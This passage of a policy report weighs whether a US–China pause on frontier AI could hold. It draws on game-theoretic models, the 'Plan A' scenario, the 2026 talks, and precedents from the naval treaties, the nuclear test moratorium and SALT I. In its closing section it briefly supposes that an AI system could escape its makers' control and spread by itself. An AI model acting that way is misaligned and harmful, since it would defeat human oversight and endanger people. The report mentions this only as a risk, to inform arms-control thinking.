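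Great danger supports restraint at any delay in the firms' model, but in Gan's it can make a state too frightened to answer a breach. The difference comes from what a cheater stands to gain. In Gan's model, a cheating state expects to win control if its rival doesn't respond, and it accepts a high risk of catastrophe for that. Persuading governments that a race is dangerous may therefore not be enough if they still believe that winning it would bring control.

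### Plan A

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040: Plan A*, from July 2026, is a detailed scenario for an agreement between the United States and China. In Gan's summary, the two countries agree in 2029 not to race to superintelligence. They pause in 2035, when AI matches top human experts, and resume in 2040. During the pause, each side declares its compute, inspectors count chips and audit data centres, and training runs take place only in audited clusters.

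Plan A sets one capability level for two unequal countries, and it would narrow the gap between them by making all AI research public. Lifland and colleagues, several of whom helped write Plan A, say this makes verification easier and discourages companies from doing capabilities research, because their competitors would get the results too. They think such openness suits the United States better in a joint slowdown than in a unilateral one, and that much depends on whether Chinese companies would steal the secrets anyway. The trailing state would gain most, because it would see the leader's methods, but it would still need the chips to use them, so openness would not make the two countries equal.

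The plan also addresses the growth of compute during a pause. Lifland and colleagues call idle chips "dry tinder", since they could fuel a very fast takeoff if the agreement collapsed. They therefore proposed *mutually assured compute destruction*, which Fudenberg and Koh describe as sustaining cooperation through the threat of sabotaging or destroying a rival's data centres. If the threat is credible, a cheater can't count on using its stockpile, which should make a breakout less attractive. The state with more compute would have more to lose. But the threat could also give states a reason to strike first, particularly if one side thought its own data centres were more exposed.

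Cooperation in Gan's main example lasts less than a third of a five-year pause, and less than half of one even with matched safety research. Plan A has no fixed date in Gan's game, because open research and the threat to data centres would change the payoffs, but it would probably need much cheaper or faster monitoring than the example assumes. Lifland and colleagues want to develop better verification hardware, such as devices that monitor network traffic in data centres and modifications that restrict chips to running finished models. They also want early steps to limit "dark compute", or chips that inspectors can't see. They warn that without such preparation, each country might have to shut down most of its AI chips for a time to prove that it was complying.

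### What the September 2026 talks produced

The US and China are still far from negotiating such terms. According to the Center for American Progress, Bessent said on 8 September, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." On 20 September he met the Chinese vice premier He Lifeng in New York to discuss trade and AI. He said afterward that the two sides had agreed to meet again but gave no details, according to The Korea Times' *Bessent says US, China had successful meeting with focus on trade, AI* (2026). Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that China's commerce ministry described the dialogue as part of that month's trade consultations.

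Xi's state visit to Washington a few days later produced two agreements on AI. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) lists them as a dialogue on risks and benefits, with another round in November, and a communication channel for AI-related incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes almost identical wording from the two governments, except that the White House uses Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence". Neither version limits development or provides for inspections. *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026) describes the summit as short on breakthroughs and reports that Xi again called for human control of AI, whereas Trump has repeatedly dismissed fears that AI could threaten humanity.

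Before the talks, the Center for American Progress proposed five results. The governments delivered the incident channel and a date for another meeting, but not the working group on pacing. The published text doesn't define a "genuine security threat" from AI or commit either country to sharing its alignment and control research. A definition would have addressed the first of China's conditions. The think tank argues that the United States already largely meets the second condition, because it has restricted releases by Anthropic and OpenAI while exempting Chinese open-weight models from the same scheme.

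These talks are weak evidence about whether parity helps. The two countries agreed while China was still months behind, but neither had to give up anything that affects the gap. The channel could be useful in a later pause, since a government that saw signs of a secret training run could ask about it before restarting its own programme. That government would need another way to check whether the answer was true. The model testing that Bessent added to the agenda in November comes closer to what a monitored pause would need, if each side lets the other see the results.

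## What did trailing states do when earlier arms limits held back the leaders?

States have not yet agreed to limit AI, but they have limited battleships, nuclear tests and missiles. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, the test moratorium of 1958 to 1961 and the SALT I agreement of 1972 each restrained a leading state while others were behind it or had only just caught up. Trailing states gained ground in each period, though the limit was seldom the main reason.

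### The Washington Naval Treaty

The Washington Naval Treaty ended a building race that Japan could not afford. By 1921 the navy took the largest share of Japan's budget. *Peace and Disarmament* (Fanning 1994), a history of naval arms control, says that the United States could pay for a race while Japan and even Britain could not. President Warren Harding planned to use this advantage. In an article for the U.S. Naval Institute, the historian Roger Dingman quotes him as saying he would talk sweetly to the other powers at first and, if they refused, tell them it was a race. Japan's chief delegate, Katō Tomosaburō, also saw a benefit in a deal, because it would oblige the Americans to shrink the fleet that threatened Japan, according to the National WWII Museum's *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22*.

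The five signatories, the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy, agreed to start almost no new capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers) for ten years. The three largest navies also agreed to scrap many of those they had or were building. The treaty text, in Foreign Relations of the United States' *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (1922), gives the United States and Britain a long-term ceiling of 525,000 tons each, Japan 315,000, and France and Italy 175,000 each. The American and Japanese ceilings were close to the 500,650 and 301,320 tons the two countries kept at the start. Japan therefore began with 60% of the American tonnage and could not exceed that share. In return, it got a ban on new American and British bases across much of the western Pacific.

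The mutual freeze on building battleships worked. A second treaty, signed in London in 1930, extended it through 1936 (NavWeaps' *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament* reproduces the clause). In the early 1930s American battleships still had about 173% of the firepower of Japan's, according to StrategyPage's *An Overlooked Angle on the Naval Arms Limitation Treaties*.

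The 1922 treaty barred cruisers from exceeding 10,000 tons or carrying guns larger than eight inches, but a navy could build as many as it liked. Naval rivalry shifted to cruisers at once. Within six years Japan had built or begun a larger tonnage of modern cruisers than the United States, according to a strongly pro-navy article published by the U.S. Naval Institute (1966). Navies also built up to the size limit. In February 1932 the United States had seven heavy cruisers under construction and Japan had four, all listed at exactly 10,000 tons. Some Japanese cruisers actually weighed more.

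A conference at Geneva in 1927 failed to limit cruisers, largely because the British and Americans quarrelled over their size and number. The London treaty of 1930 set ceilings for cruisers, destroyers and submarines. The table compares each navy's tonnage in 1932 with its ceilings. The tonnages come from a Senate document reproduced in the historian Andrade's 1966 thesis, *United States Naval Policy in the Disarmament Era, 1921-1937*. They include ships in service and under construction but exclude those old enough to be replaced under the treaties. The ceilings, as printed by the National Library of New Zealand, date from 1922 for carriers and 1930 for the other ships.

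| Type of ship, February 1932 | United States, tons | Share of US ceiling | Japan, tons | Share of Japan's ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft carriers | 91,300 | 68% | 68,870 | 85% |
| Heavy cruisers | 142,900 | 79% | 108,400 | 100% |
| Light cruisers | 70,500 | 49% | 98,455 | 98% |
| Destroyers | 88,950 | 59% | 110,019 | 104% |
| All four | 393,650 | 65% | 385,744 | 98% |

The treaties allowed Japan 65% of the American tonnage in these four types, but it had 98%. Japan's gain looks smaller when old ships are counted. Hansard's *Naval Armaments* records figures a British minister gave Parliament, which show Japan's whole fleet growing from 60% of the American one in November 1918 to 67% at the start of 1930. But many of the old American ships were of little use. At the end of 1933 the United States had 708,550 tons of modern warships of all kinds, 60% of what the treaties permitted.

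The treaties allowed the United States to build the missing ships, but Congress refused to pay for them, and President Herbert Hoover wanted to cut spending and hoped for further disarmament. Andrade points out that the 1930 ceilings let the United States expand considerably while holding Britain and Japan back, and that it did not take the opportunity. The treaties may have contributed indirectly to the shortfall by making a large fleet seem less urgent.

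American admirals complained that the limits had weakened their navy, and after the Second World War the naval historian Samuel Eliot Morison blamed the treaties for leaving Guam and the Philippines defenceless. Andrade doubts that the United States lost anything from the battleship limit. Congress would probably never have paid for the full battleship programme begun in 1916, and even if it had, Japan would probably have built its fleet to well above 60% of American strength. If so, the limit protected the leader's position better than a race would have.

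### Why Japan left

Japan's admirals had wanted 70% of American naval strength from the beginning. The 1930 London treaty gave Japan just under 70% in the smaller ships overall, but little more than 60% in heavy cruisers, which both navies thought essential in battle. To soften this, the Americans agreed to finish their last heavy cruisers late, so that Japan would have 72% of American heavy cruiser strength in 1935 and a lower percentage afterwards. The compromise set off a bitter fight in Tokyo. A gunman shot the prime minister who had pushed it through, and opponents of the treaties gradually took over the navy.

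Andrade writes that by 1933 Japan could expect to arrive at the next conference, due in 1935, with about as much modern tonnage as the United States in every category except battleships. Earlier conferences had based their limits on existing ships, so that tonnage would have given Japan a good case for equal limits. But in June 1933 President Franklin Roosevelt set aside $238 million for new warships as a public works programme, and Japan announced more ships the following month. In 1934 Congress authorised the 102 ships the United States needed to reach its treaty strength.

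Japan gave notice that December, as the treaty allowed. It asked for an end to the ratio system in its formal note, *The Japanese Ambassador (Saito) to the Secretary of State*. A statement reported in Papers Past's *Full Security* said that the ratios no longer protected Japan and proposed replacing them with a "common upper limit" set as low as possible. Larger navies would scrap ships to reach it, and smaller ones could build up to it.

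The proposal resembled a threshold pause, except that the leaders would also have had to give up ships they already owned. The American delegate, Norman Davis, rejected it in January 1936, arguing that "equal armaments do not insure equal security" (*The Chairman of the American Delegation (Davis) to the Secretary of State*). A country with short distances to defend needs fewer ships than one with scattered possessions, so a Japanese fleet of equal size would have dominated its own part of the ocean. The Japanese delegates walked out the same day, and the treaty lapsed at the end of the year.

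The agreement was therefore easiest to make when the gap was wide and Japan expected to lose a race. It broke down after Japan had nearly caught up in the ships that the 1922 treaty did not limit, just as the United States was starting to pull away again. This fits the worry that a shift in power makes old terms unacceptable. But Japan might have left the agreement even if the gap had stayed the same, because much else had changed. Japan had invaded Manchuria in 1931 and left the League of Nations in 1933. Dingman adds that governments thought in the 1920s that cutting arms would bring prosperity, but believed in the 1930s that building warships would help end the Depression.

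### The nuclear test moratorium

The nuclear testing moratorium that began in the autumn of 1958 was more like a threshold pause in that it applied only to the leaders. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain were the only countries with nuclear weapons, and only they agreed to stop testing. Any other country could keep working towards its first bomb.

The Soviet Union was reluctant to stop testing while it was behind. Time's *The Atom* reported at the time that the Soviet ambassador to the United Nations said his country meant to keep testing until it reached rough parity with the Americans and British for that year. The American secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, relayed one explanation, that Soviet scientists had learned how much more the Americans knew while discussing test detection with Western scientists in Geneva that summer. If so, preparing to verify the agreement had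 made the trailing side less willing to sign it.

France exploded its first nuclear bomb in the Algerian desert in February 1960 and tested three more by April 1961. The testing moratorium among the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain did little to cause this, because the French government had ordered preparations for a test in early 1960 before those three countries stopped testing. France also remained far behind them. Its first test came more than 14 years after the first American one, and it did not test a hydrogen bomb until August 1968.

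France's tests still damaged the agreement. When the Soviet Union announced at the end of August 1961 that it would resume testing, it complained that France, an American ally, had been testing all along. The crisis over Berlin, where the Wall had just gone up, probably mattered more. But a country outside a pause can give one of the parties an excuse to leave, even if that country is too weak to affect the balance of power.

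The Soviet test series began on 1 September. A chronology of American atomic history, reproduced by the human rights group ICAAD, lists explosions estimated at 30 and 50 megatons on 23 and 30 October. Nobody could have organised tests on that scale in a day, so preparations must have begun during the moratorium. The United States resumed underground testing within two weeks but did not begin a large atmospheric series until April 1962.

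Some of that delay came from President John F. Kennedy's reluctance. Earlier in the year the American military had pressed to resume testing because it thought the moratorium was delaying new weapons, according to the Office of the Historian's *Summary of Print Volume VII*. Kennedy and his secretary of state, Dean Rusk, had misgivings. The moratorium had stopped Soviet tests for as long as American ones, so the United States lost little ground to the Soviet Union until it ended. The advantage then went to the side that had prepared to restart. This is the danger in Gan's agreement game, where cooperation ends sooner if the leader needs a month or two to resume.

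### The test ban that France and China refused

In August 1963 the same three powers signed a treaty banning tests in the atmosphere, underwater and in outer space. More than 100 other countries joined, but France and China did not, as Atomic Archive's *Limited Test Ban Treaty* records.

President Charles de Gaulle said that the ban would not reduce the American and Soviet arsenals, so France would go on building its own. China's government called the treaty a fraud, meant to preserve the nuclear monopoly of the three powers that had written it. It proposed a world conference to abolish nuclear weapons. The charge that the treaty entrenched the leading powers had some basis. The treaty applied the same rule to everyone, but it allowed underground tests, which the United States already knew how to carry out. A newcomer would have had to learn this more difficult method before its first explosion.

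After their refusals, France went on testing in the atmosphere until 1974 and China until 1980. According to Atomic Archive's chronology, China tested its first atomic bomb in October 1964 and a hydrogen bomb 32 months later, in June 1967. France took eight and a half years between the two. The National Security Archive (2003) adds that the treaty deepened the split between the Soviet Union and China.

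Yet the ban survived, and the three original parties kept their tests underground, because neither France nor China had an arsenal that threatened to overtake theirs. Their lead was wide enough that they could safely ignore countries that refused to join. An AI agreement without China would have little of that safety, because Chinese models are only months behind, but an agreement between the United States and China that left out everyone else might have it.

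### SALT I

No treaty caused the change in the missile balance that preceded the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks, which opened in 1969. The United States, already far ahead in long-range missiles in 1961, built quickly until 1967, when it stopped at 1,054 land-based launchers because its planners thought that was enough. The Soviet Union kept building. It had 900 launchers in 1968, according to an American official's memorandum described in the Nixon Foundation's *A Glimpse of Nixon's Strategic Arms Concerns* (2016). Four years later it had 1,618, counting those still under construction.

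This may be the closest case on record to a leader halting alone. The Soviet Union caught up with the United States in number of launchers within about two years and then passed it. But the United States had halted only the number of launchers. It was fitting its missiles with several warheads, each aimed at a different target, and in 1972 it still had roughly twice as many warheads as the Soviet Union.

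The agreement signed in May 1972 held both sides to the launchers they had or were already building. Arms Control Association's *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I)* gives these numbers:

| | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| Land-based long-range missile launchers | 1,054 | 1,618 |
| Submarine missile launchers at the start | 656 | 740 |
| Total at the start | 1,710 | 2,358 |
| Most submarine launchers allowed | 710 | 950 |
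| Most modern missile submarines allowed | 44 | 62 |

Either side could go above its starting number of submarine launchers only by retiring older launchers, so neither side's total could grow. Under these limits, the Soviet Union's total was 38% higher than that of the United States.

Many Americans found this hard to accept. The administration argued that the freeze stopped the side that was still building. Briefing notes from that month, *Special SALT BriefNotes* (1972), said the United States had no active programme for new missile submarines when the talks began, and could not launch a new type before 1978 even if it hurried. The Soviet Union was producing eight or nine submarines a year. Within five years it could have had 80 to 85, carrying more than 1,000 missiles, but the agreement capped it at 62 submarines and 950 missiles. Supporters also pointed out that the United States was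 well ahead in bombers and warheads, which the agreement did not count.

Critics answered that the United States would lose its advantage in warheads, because Soviet missiles were larger and could eventually carry more. Senator Henry Jackson persuaded Congress to ask that any future treaty not set lower limits for the United States than for the Soviet Union. His complaint was much like Japan's in 1934, although the United States was the richer side. Both objected to accepting the smaller number in writing, whatever the military effect.

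As the critics had warned, the Soviet Union tested its first missiles with several independently aimed warheads in 1973 and deployed them within a few years. The rivalry had moved from launchers to warheads, much as naval rivalry had earlier moved from battleships to cruisers. In 1974 the two governments agreed to base the next treaty on a limit of 2,400 missiles and bombers combined for each side.

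Rough parity seems to have helped the two sides agree to a freeze. Moscow would have had little reason to accept one in 1961, when it had four long-range missiles to America's 40. By 1972 neither side could expect to gain much from a few hundred more launchers, though the two forces were so different that it was still unclear what counted as equal. A companion treaty on missile defences avoided that problem by giving both sides the same limit, first 200 interceptors and later 100. It lasted 30 years, until the United States withdrew in 2002. By then the United States had pulled ahead, as Russia was far weaker than the Soviet Union had been.

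### What carries over to AI

These governments limited things they could count. A battleship takes years to build in a shipyard, and the Washington treaty required each power to report the keel-laying date and size of each new ship. Nuclear explosions in the atmosphere spread detectable fallout, and satellites could photograph missile silos. The agreements left out underground tests and warheads, which were much harder to check, and states kept competing in those areas. In AI, large data centres are the nearest equivalent to silos, while better training methods are as hard to see as the warheads inside a missile. A limit on compute alone would therefore probably push developers to compete on efficiency, where Chinese companies have had the most practice.

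How fast Japan or the Soviet Union caught up is a poor guide to AI. When the United States stopped building battleships or missiles, its rivals could not use the existing ones to make their own. Knowledge did spread, most famously when Soviet spies obtained the design of the American plutonium bomb, but the Soviet Union still had to build reactors and factories before it could use the design. Both countries relied mainly on their own industry, so they had no reason to slow down as they caught up, unlike AI developers that depend on distilling a leader's models.

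The leaders also had much more time. Japan had to give two years' notice before leaving the naval treaty. The United States expected to need until about 1942 to complete the building programme it authorised in 1934, but that pace was tolerable because Japan also built ships slowly. If China could match a halted United States in eight to 12 months, a mistake like the one Congress made in the 1920s would matter much sooner. American wealth did eventually restore the naval lead, which supports Parrack's argument that a state with far more resources can recover lost ground, but only in a contest where a state can survive being behind for a few years.

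The risks of warships and nuclear weapons also differ from those of AI. A battleship was dangerous mainly if someone used it in a war, so a trailing navy could catch up without endangering anyone by accident. Nuclear tests are a closer comparison, because fallout from French and Chinese explosions reached people in other countries. But even a bomb could not escape its makers' control and spread by itself, as an AI system might. Naval and nuclear history is therefore some evidence about whether rivals keep agreements, but very little about whether it is safe for more of them to reach the frontier.

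Bargaining over an AI freeze would probably resemble bargaining over earlier arms limits. Japan accepted 60% of the American naval limit when it was weak and asked for equality once it had built up to its ceilings. The US Congress asked for equality as soon as the Soviet Union had more missiles. If China signed a freeze while it was behind, it would probably ask for better terms as its prospects improved, whether or not it had broken any rules. The Washington treaty provided for a conference after eight years to take account of new technology, but an AI agreement would need its first review within months.
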